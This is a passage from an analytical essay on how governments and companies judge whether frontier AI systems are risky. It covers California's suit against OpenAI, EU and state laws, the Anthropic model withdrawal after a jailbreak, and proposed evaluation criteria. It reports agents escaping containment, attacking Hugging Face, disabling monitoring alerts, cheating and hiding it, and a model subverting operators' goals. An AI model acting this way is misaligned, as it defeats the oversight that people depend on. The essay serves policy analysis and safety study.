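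California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public, and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up its profits from those practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). These are allegations, and the count of escapes, like the other counts, is given without a total to compare it with.

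If the attack was foreseeable, OpenAI already had enough evidence in June to judge that its test system was dangerous. The record supports California on this point. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. Axios reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents using such a board to move through the network, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July.

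The general kind of failure was predictable, because agents had already escaped onto the internet in the same sort of test. In OpenAI's defence, nobody could have predicted that Hugging Face would be the target, and the people who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals should have triggered a response sooner.

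OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a good argument against suing only one company, but it does little to show that nobody could have foreseen the attack, since a problem that every lab had recognised would have been easier to foresee.

The suit also gives some evidence that such behaviour is not confined to tests. Bonta points out that OpenAI reported in October that agents doing everyday work inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

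## How governments decide that a model is a risk

California sued OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, but governments also have criteria meant to apply before an attack happens. The EU looks at how much computing was used to train a model, while California and New York define the harms and incidents that concern them. The US Commerce Department published no criterion when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

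### The EU's computing threshold

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their abilities could cause large-scale damage across the EU. *Article 51* presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This threshold is a hundred times the 10²³ operations that the European Commission uses as one criterion for a general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

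The threshold leaves little room for dispute. A developer can estimate how much computing it will use before training starts, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will, as the European Commission's *Article 52* explains. The extra duties can therefore apply before anyone outside the company has used the model.

But the number doesn't measure danger. The European Commission explains in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that it wants to capture the most advanced models at a given time, and that this group may change as the technology advances and society adapts. A model's rank is a poor guide to its risk, because a model that can help a novice make a weapon does not become safer when stronger models come out, unless defences have improved.

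The threshold also misses smaller models that are just as capable. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and its developer would not have to notify the Commission. Lawmakers anticipated this problem in a recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya publishes. They called the number an initial threshold that the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks. Even an adjusted threshold would not reflect a jailbreak or a theft of the weights, since neither changes how much computing went into training.

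The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent abilities or impact, acting on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces this part of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its training data, the computing used, benchmark results and the model's reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access. Reach can grow while a model is on the market, so a model can become a systemic risk in the legal sense without being changed.

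A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, it has to show with substantiated arguments that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof, as Anthropic did under the rule that made it tighten its safeguards for Claude Opus 4. If the Commission is not convinced, the model remains classified as one with systemic risk.

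Classification only means that the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers who sign the Code of Practice, which they can do to show that they comply, also judge whether the risk is acceptable. They assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, they define measurable tiers, mostly in terms of what the model can do, and must include at least one tier above the one the model has reached. If the risk is unacceptable, they are supposed to hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it. They also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

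Defining a tier that the model has not yet reached makes a warning about the next model specific enough to check. But the developer chooses both the tiers and the level of risk it will accept, so the Code has the same weakness as the companies' own thresholds. The Commission can at least see the reasoning and object.

### Definitions of catastrophe in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines the harm directly. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

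- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law sets numerical thresholds for harm but not for probability, so the result depends on what counts as "material". In the invented power-grid example, each shutdown causes exactly $1 billion in harm, but the law requires more than $1 billion. Much of that harm would probably be lost business, which may not count as property damage. Ten shutdowns at $900 million each would also fall short if they were separate incidents.

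Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state. They have 15 days from discovering the incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Suppose, for example, that an AI agent at a company finds a login left in a file and uses it to copy a frontier model's weights to a rented server. An engineer notices six hours later and deletes the copy. Nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged.

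| Kind of incident under SB 53 | Does the near miss count? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to the weights, or copying of them, that leads to physical harm | No, because no harm followed |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | No, for the same reason |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, for the same reason |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Not unless the agent deceived the company |

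If the agent had disguised the transfer as a routine backup, the last kind might apply, although deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count. The company would first have to decide that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it could argue that a copy deleted after six hours did not. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would have had to qualify in the same way. If a human thief had taken the weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under this law until somebody was harmed.

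New York's RAISE Act originally handled this case better. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to report an escape of the weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", even if no harm had followed. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages, which looks laxer than California's threshold of 50 people.

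Later amendments dropped the ban and largely replaced New York's definitions with California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. That is much shorter than 15 days, but developers would still not have to report the near miss. The EU's Code of Practice is better here because signatories report serious security breaches within five days, and the code lists a model copying its own weights out of a company as one of those breaches.

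### Testing escalation criteria on real incidents

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests whether criteria of this kind catch the incidents they should. It uses eight criteria based on AI laws and on reporting rules in fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety. An assessor applies them in order, starting with whether AI helped cause the incident. Some events, such as help with a mass-casualty weapon or theft of a model's weights, lead to escalation even if nobody has been harmed. For other incidents, the assessor considers related cases, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders or can be reversed, and whether the incident was a near miss. The assessor then decides whether to escalate the incident internationally, send an alert or discard it.

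The team applied the criteria to ten incidents and then varied the details to see when the result would change. Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude led to immediate escalation. An agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its code led only to an alert. The criteria excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

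Gomez and colleagues do not report how often different assessors agreed, or how often the different criteria gave the same result. They acknowledge that other people might judge the cases differently. Two results look especially dependent on judgement. In one, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The other concerned psychological harm to chatbot users. The severity test requires level 4 on a five-level scale, and neither case scored above level 3 in any single category of harm. Gomez and colleagues say both passed once the assessors grouped many small harms together.

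The study is therefore weak evidence that these eight criteria work. It is more useful for its analysis of where criteria fail, which also draws on the text of the EU and California laws.

Most triggers in both laws require confirmed harm, even when the danger is clear earlier. A developer may see its model help someone work on a weapon but never find out what that person did next. People who later see the harm may not know that a model was involved. Gomez and colleagues contrast these triggers with the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people die.

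Assessing incidents one at a time misses harm that accumulates. European financial firms must add up computer failures that share a cause, but SB 53 has no such rule. Adding up incidents matters for severe harm too. Anthropic's four hacking incidents all resulted from the open internet connection, and they look more serious together than separately.

Some legal terms are also too vague for a developer to test, such as "serious harm to a person's health" in the EU's law. California's numerical thresholds are clear but exclude a great deal that falls below them. Rules about incidents also work poorly for ongoing harm. Gomez and colleagues recommend handling such harm the way banks handle fraud, by measuring the normal rate and acting when it rises abnormally. A regulator could do the same with agents' attempts to get around their controls, if developers all counted them the same way.

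### Why Anthropic had to withdraw two models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model, to a small group of partners. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreign nationals in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

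In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave other reasons, saying that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. The official wanted the models to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks.

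Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the danger. The company said the letter gave no specific details, but it understood that the jailbreak involved Fable 5. It had seen the technique used to find a few minor, already known software flaws. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. This is consistent with the official's account if the request to pause came after the approval. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a report that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

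The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic then tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight it tried could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

If these tests are right, the marginal risk from what Amazon demonstrated was close to zero. They do not show what else the technique could make the model do. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities, but it had an obvious interest in saying so. A government that had just learned of a weakness in the safeguards had good reason to spend a few days finding out how serious it was.

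### What changed before the models returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, which according to Bove included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The technical change was a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. That rate applies to one known technique, so it gives little idea of how often a new one would succeed. Anthropic had not retrained the model to make it less capable, and it said the behaviour it was now blocking had been routine defensive work.

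Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, share information about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Google and Microsoft, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate jailbreaks by how far they take someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily people can find them. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when there was no agreed way to judge whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify a withdrawal.

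According to Frenkel and Swanson, Lutnick's letter of 30 June mentioned Anthropic's commitments to detect security risks, work on standards and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke them or circumstances changed. But according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded the government.

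### What remains undisclosed

The government has not published the assessment behind the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, either the government was worried about something other than the strength of the safeguards, or CAISI formed that view only after the order.

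No one outside the government has seen a general rule for deciding that a model is a risk. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their models up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later withheld key documents from a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the public does not know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

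So people outside the government know about one observation (the jailbreak) and the verdict, but not the rule the government used to get from one to the other. They cannot tell whether the order was a false alarm, and other developers cannot tell whether their models would fail the same test.

### For and against deciding case by case

Speed is the best argument for discretion. Writing a law takes years, and California's law gives a developer 15 days to report an incident. Lutnick acted three days after the release. Because Anthropic runs the models on computers it controls, it could also switch them off within hours and on again later, so a mistaken order could be reversed. Even critics accept some of this argument. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration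 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model.

How much a quick withdrawal achieves depends on what people do while the system is off. In the power-grid example, the spread of a jailbreak raises the expected rate to 0.4 attacks a year. Switching the system off for 19 days would prevent about 0.02 attacks, or $21 million in expected harm. Repairing the safeguards to bring the rate back to 0.02 a year would prevent about $380 million in expected harm every year, so most of the benefit comes from the repair. A withdrawal is worth much more if attackers are already using the jailbreak or if the developer would not otherwise repair the safeguards.

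More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, no developer could release a new model, because no known safeguard stops all jailbreaks. This argument holds against a rule that requires perfect safeguards. A rule that considered how much a jailbreak helps an attacker would avoid the problem, but the government did not announce one.

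When the government doesn't state its rule for deciding that a model is a risk, people also suspect other motives. The administration had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the resulting system "arbitrary" and raised the suspicion that officials were not very worried about the model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat and what a company must do to remove it. The public evidence can't show whether retaliation played a part, but a published criterion would have made that question less important.

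The legal basis is uncertain as well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In its published opinions, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. If a court agrees, the government could lose the power to apply export controls to models at a time when it has a better case for using it.

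The order still changed how other companies behave. At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools" it can use if they don't follow the voluntary route.

I think the power to act quickly is justified, but most of the secrecy isn't. Officials may have to keep the details of a jailbreak secret while it still works, but they could publish how much added danger justifies withdrawing a model and what would end the withdrawal. The jailbreak in Amazon's report no longer works against Fable 5, so the case for keeping the assessment secret is weaker now than it was in June.

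### Which rules can condemn a model already in use

| Rule | Can it remove a model already in use? | What it does to the next release |
|---|---|---|
| EU computing threshold | No, it only adds duties | Adds the same duties, sometimes before release |
| EU enforcement powers | Yes, under Article 93 of the Act | Can restrict it |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Require the developer to publish its safety plans and assessments |
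| US export controls, as used in June | Yes, within hours | Give developers a reason to seek approval first |

Article 93 allows the European Commission to demand that a developer reduce a model's risks, restrict the model or withdraw it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself and order the developer to reduce risks if the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. Of the powers in the table, this is the closest to a public procedure for judging an existing system, but it is slower than an export control letter, and deciding whether a concern is "serious and substantiated" still requires judgement.

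The state laws mostly let the developer decide whether its model is a risk. California can fine a company that fails to report an incident, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own safety framework. A company that openly reports a high risk can keep selling its model if its framework allows it. It can also loosen the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. California's suit against OpenAI asks a judge to order changes, but this requires a court case after the damage has occurred.

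Export controls were the only one of these tools used to take a frontier model off the market in the summer of 2026, but they cannot remove every comparable model. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, comes from a Chinese company, and the Commerce Department cannot order that company to withdraw it.

A verdict that a model is not a risk also needs rules for when it expires, because a new jailbreak can make it out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when one of them stops being true. The Code of Practice's six-month updates are a step in this direction, but a finding may depend on a filter that someone could break long before the next update.

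## Observable criteria for a system that already exists

Companies, outside researchers and governments have judged existing AI systems in at least six different ways. Most of them never stated what would have changed their verdict, so much of the last column below is inferred from their reasoning.

| Case | Observation | Who judged | Rule | Verdict | What would have reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
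| Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent | Mixed results on biology tests | The developers | Act unless tests rule the ability out | Release with stricter safeguards | Scores clearly below the threshold |
| Active Site trial | 4 of 77 novices finished with AI, 5 of 76 without | Outside researchers | More finishers with AI than chance would explain | No uplift shown on the main measure | About 15 finishers with AI |
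| Anthropic's risk reports | Over-eager behaviour, no sign of hidden goals, later some real attacks | Anthropic, then METR | Overall judgement, no stated limit | "Very low", later "low" | Evidence of a hidden dangerous goal |
| METR's assessment of four companies | Agents often cheated but hid it badly | METR | A rogue deployment needs means, motive and opportunity | Small ones plausible, robust ones not | Agents that could stay hidden during an investigation |
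| Attacks during cybersecurity tests | Agents broke into real systems | The developers, AISI and METR | None set in advance | Unsafe as tested, ordinary use unsettled | For ordinary use, similar attacks with normal safeguards on |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A jailbreak | US Commerce Department | Undisclosed | Withdrawn, then restored | Apparently a new filter and promises from Anthropic |

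No one showed that a catastrophe was likely in any of these cases. The assessors differed mostly in the rule they applied, which often affected their conclusions more than the evidence did. The Active Site trial looked for a statistically clear difference. Under that standard, OpenAI would have released ChatGPT agent with ordinary safeguards, because it had no definitive evidence against it. Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 would have required tighter controls at all four companies that METR assessed, because METR could not rule out small rogue deployments there.

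A judge who picks the rule after seeing the evidence can easily arrive at the convenient verdict. It is safer to fix the criteria first, and these cases suggest six:

1. Uplift: people or agents using the system succeed at a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, more often than a control group, by a margin that evaluators set beforehand.
2. Unsanctioned harm: under ordinary instructions, the system takes a harmful action that nobody authorised, and does it again when somebody reruns the task.
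3. Reach: people who would misuse the system can get at its dangerous abilities through a public product, a badly vetted account, theft or a download.
4. Safeguard failure: testers have measured how often the safeguards fail, and the rate is too high for the risk to stay within its limit.
5. Incident: the system has contributed to real harm, or only luck or an outsider's caution prevented the harm.
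6. Exhausted tests: the system passes the tests that developers used to rule the danger out, and nobody has a harder one ready.

### Uplift and exhausted tests

The margin for uplift should come from how much risk people will accept. In the invented power-grid example, the attackers' chance of success could rise 2.5-fold before the system as released reached its risk limit. If about 7% of the control group succeeds, as in the Active Site trial, researchers need roughly 160 people in each group, about twice as many as that trial had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large.

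Luca Righetti (2024) argues in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* that, on most existing tests, a model that fails is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. He proposes a trial in which novices get $50,000, a garage-style laboratory and perhaps three months to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish. They would have to find the method, buy the equipment and get past suppliers' checks themselves. Active Site's participants worked on separate tasks in an already equipped laboratory, so even a positive result would have been less convincing than one from Righetti's trial.

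Righetti wants people to agree in advance on which result would justify costly action, but leaves open whether 5% of novices succeeding would be enough, or 50%. The answer also depends on how many people would try. A 5% success rate among a million people means 50,000 successes, while a 50% rate among ten people means five.

False alarms about uplift usually come from tasks that are easier than the real one, such as writing a plan. Missed uplift comes from small trials, old models and participants with too little expertise to benefit. One reader of Righetti's post asked what it would mean if both groups, with and without the AI system, often succeeded. That would be terrible news, but the danger would not come from the AI system, and better safeguards on the model would do little to reduce it.

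A model passing every available test for a dangerous ability is weaker evidence of risk than measured uplift. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two assumptions behind many safety arguments: that a model which doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't do harm with it, and that evaluators will see weaker forms of an ability before the dangerous form appears. Once a model passes the tests, its developer can no longer use the first assumption to argue that it is safe. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted the researcher Buck Shlegeris as predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". His prediction came true for biology that May, when Anthropic could not rule out the dangerous ability in Opus 4.

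A typical false alarm is a model that passes an easy test, such as a biology exam, but still can't help anyone make a weapon. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that by the start of December 2026, two models had solved the hardest hacking exercise AISI had built, even though AISI had not planted a flaw for them to find. Passing a test this hard is direct evidence of a dangerous ability, and it also means that AISI can no longer use the exercise to measure further improvement.

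Evaluators can also miss a danger because they haven't tested the most capable version of a model. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* criticizes developers for not testing versions specially trained for a dangerous task, and says that only OpenAI has committed to doing so. Without such tests, a low score looks reassuring even though someone with the model's weights could train such a version.

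Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes that developers describe "limit evals", the hardest tests of a dangerous ability that they could in principle run within a year or so. If a model does well even on those, he would assume a strong possibility that it has the ability, because no practical test remains that could show otherwise.

### Unsanctioned harm and incidents

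In the criterion for unsanctioned harm, "ordinary instructions" means what a customer or employee would ask for, with the usual tools and safeguards in place. The typical false alarm comes from a test in which the model is told to hack a target and wrongly assured that the target is fictional. Rerunning the test helps to identify such cases, as it did for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. But neither model was following ordinary instructions, so their attacks do not meet the criterion. OpenAI's report that agents doing everyday work could turn off its monitoring comes closer to meeting it.

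A company can miss this kind of evidence by not reading its own records, as Anthropic did for months after the January attack. It can also classify the behaviour as a future risk. Anthropic's safety policy gave an AI system's attempts to subvert its operators' goals as an example of a future risk, and a couple of months later Anthropic demonstrated the behaviour in its own model. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer point this out and ask how far abilities would have to progress before the company called it a present risk. An experiment alone would not meet the criterion unless ordinary instructions had produced the behaviour, but it should at least have led the company to ask whether the risk was already present.

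An incident is the easiest evidence to understand, but it only proves a risk of harm on roughly the same scale. The 2025 espionage campaign showed that Claude could contribute to break-ins while its safeguards were on, but it is little evidence of whether Claude could help shut down a power grid. Near misses should count too. In AISI's exercise, a volunteer kept malicious code out of a public project by refusing it, and assessors should not count his good judgement as one of the model's safeguards.

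False alarms usually come from incidents in which the attacker used AI but would have done just as well without it, while the harms that go unnoticed are usually rare, slow or secret.

### Reach and safeguard failure

A system with a hundred million users may offer nothing useful to someone making a weapon, so popularity alone doesn't show that a system poses a risk. Evaluators can also miss an unlisted route to the system, such as the unfiltered access that Anthropic's contractors had.

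How often safeguards can acceptably fail depends on the rest of the chain. If the power-grid model has the ability, its safeguards can fail once in 40 attempts before the system reaches the limit of 0.05 attacks a year. By the rule of three, testers would need about 120 attempts in a row without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher. The attempts would also have to resemble those of real attackers, and the failure rate can be much higher for new jailbreaks than for a known one. A jailbreak causes a false alarm if it only releases material that weaker models already provide. Anthropic says this was true of the jailbreak that led to the withdrawal of Fable 5.

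Releasing a model's weights for download permanently changes both criteria. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the developer cannot recall the weights and that users can remove the safeguards by training the model further. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly trained to lack safeguards. Developers can make safeguards roughly ten times harder to remove by choosing the original training data carefully, but Casper says the best current methods resist only a few dozen to a couple of hundred steps of hostile training. An evaluator should therefore assume that the safeguards will fail every time.

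With free access and no working safeguards, the power-grid model stays within the limit only if the chance that it has the ability is at most 1.25% (40 × 0.0125 × 0.1 = 0.05). A developer would have to be almost 99% sure that the model lacked the ability before publishing the weights. If the developer instead ran the model on its own computers with safeguards that failed 2% of the time, it would not have to rule out the ability.

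The developer also has to consider what people will do with the weights years later. *You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026) mainly argues that later progress in safety does not reach a model that is already out. Mcmurchie adds that biological abilities will be just as deadly in 2035. Hacking abilities may become less dangerous sooner, since people fix known flaws in software. None of this is a reason to withhold weak models. Özcan and colleagues credit open models with enabling research and giving more people access to powerful tools, and for a model that clearly lacks dangerous abilities, those benefits come with little risk.

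### Which criteria are enough

| Harm at stake | Enough alone | Enough together |
|---|---|---|
| Limited harm, such as a data breach | An incident, or unsanctioned harm | Uplift, reach and safeguard failure |
| Catastrophe through misuse | Only an incident on that scale | Uplift, reach and safeguard failure; with downloadable weights, uplift is enough |
| Catastrophe through an AI system acting against human control | Only an incident on that scale | Unsanctioned harm, plus evidence that the system could avoid discovery and survive a shutdown |

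Uplift alone does not establish a risk, because the model may be kept where nobody can misuse it. Reach and safeguard failure together are not enough either, since most chatbots have many users and nearly all have had their safeguards broken. Unsanctioned harm alone can be enough to establish a risk of a data breach, because an agent inside a company's network does not need a criminal to give it access. To cause a catastrophe, the agent would also need the stealth and persistence that METR found missing in the spring.

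The table omits exhausted tests because they never show that a system is dangerous. They do justify precautions when the harm would be catastrophic and the system is within reach. Stricter filters are usually a small enough burden to be worthwhile on that basis, but withdrawing the system completely might not be.

Requiring a combination of criteria lets a developer dismiss each one in turn as unproven. If uplift, reach and safeguard failure each have an independent 50% chance of being met, there is a 12.5% chance that all three are met, even though none has been proved. That probability is far too high for a weapon that could kill millions. Evaluators should therefore estimate the probability that all the criteria are met, and ask for separate proof of each only when the harm is limited.

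### How the list compares with published standards

Karnofsky was writing about tripwires, abilities that would oblige a developer to strengthen its protections or delay a model. He sets five requirements:

- A plausible account of how the ability would lead to harm.
- Protections that may be hard to put in place.
- Very high potential damage without them.
- A description clear enough to guide the design of limit evals.
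- A chance that the ability will emerge fairly soon.

He defines high damage as a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion.

Uplift fits these requirements well if evaluators choose the right task. The other criteria fit less well, partly because reach, safeguards and incidents aren't abilities. The requirement about difficult protections should not apply to an existing system. Karnofsky leaves out dangers with a quick, cheap remedy because developers can apply it. That makes sense when planning ahead, but the danger from an existing system remains until somebody applies the remedy.

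His bar for damage is also too high for a general list. A power cut that caused $1 billion in damage would never qualify as a tripwire, although an operator would want to prevent it. But he is right to count damage only after society has had a chance to respond. Banks, for example, would improve their fraud detection after the first wave of AI-assisted fraud. The list should count damage the same way, or evaluators will exaggerate dangers that people can quickly adapt to.

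Companies' own frameworks are weakest at judging from the evidence whether a risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51% overall, but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

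The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard, and Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores also measure what a document contains rather than what the company does. Anthropic had the best score in a year when its filter was not running for its contractors. Still, the 28% is striking because it means companies cannot learn from one another how to decide when a risk is too high.

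Stelling and colleagues want each risk threshold to have a matching safeguard threshold. The list can supply such pairs. For example, if a model gives more than the set amount of uplift, its safeguards must fail no more than once in 40 attempts. The list does not address who makes the decision, and it shares one of the frameworks' worst gaps. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has thought of yet, and an evaluator who checks only six criteria would also miss them.

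Collman and colleagues make this point most strongly, in an essay from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series. They argue that companies treat test scores as if they showed the most a model can do, largely ignore false negatives, and give no probabilities. The same criticism applies to the list if people use it to declare a system safe, because it is better for identifying dangerous systems than for ruling out danger. Suppose that one system in ten is dangerous, and that evaluators using the criteria miss half of the dangerous ones but raise no false alarms. A system that meets none of the criteria would still have about a 5% chance of being dangerous.

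They also suspect that an honest accounting would show the companies' current risk to be unacceptable. Their criticism of the frameworks doesn't establish that, because a company's failure to estimate a risk isn't evidence that the risk is large. But without an estimate, the company has no good basis for calling the risk small.

A framework can also postpone judgement by leaving its highest safety levels undefined. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, found that the first version of Anthropic's policy did this, and warned that it could lead to complacency, with safety measures put off until some vague future threat. All six criteria make postponing judgement harder because they concern things that people can look for in today's system, though people can still delay looking.

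### Why a verdict needs a date

An evaluator's verdict applies to a model with particular tools, users and safeguards at the time of the evaluation. Kasirzadeh points out that people can make a model more capable after its release by building better software around it or giving it more computing time per answer. They can also combine several models that are each harmless alone. Stelling and colleagues note that new ways of attacking a model may require new safeguards even if its abilities don't change.

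Suppose that events that would overturn a favourable verdict happen at random, about once every six months. The verdict then has an 85% chance of still being right after one month, but only 37% after six. A safety team that keeps quoting it for a year will probably be wrong for much of that time.

Each verdict should therefore have an expiry date, and some events should reopen it sooner:

- The developer gives the model new tools or permissions.
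- New groups of people get access, or somebody steals or publishes the weights.
- Somebody finds a jailbreak or a gap in monitoring.
- An old incident comes to light.

The last of these can also show that a verdict was already wrong when the developer gave it, as the discovery of the contractor gap did for Anthropic's February rating.

Most changes affect only one or two criteria, so a developer usually does not need to repeat the whole assessment. After a new jailbreak, the power-grid operator can keep its estimate of the model's ability, measure the new failure rate and redo one multiplication. The expensive uplift trial can wait until the model or its tools improve. Developers cannot recall downloadable weights, but reassessing the model can still warn the people who have to defend against it.

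### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each company had discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptography used to secure the internet. Their researchers had found them independently while testing unreleased models. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but they did not name any algorithm. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026), neither the companies nor the US government has revealed whether the affected standards are merely weaker than people thought or completely broken.

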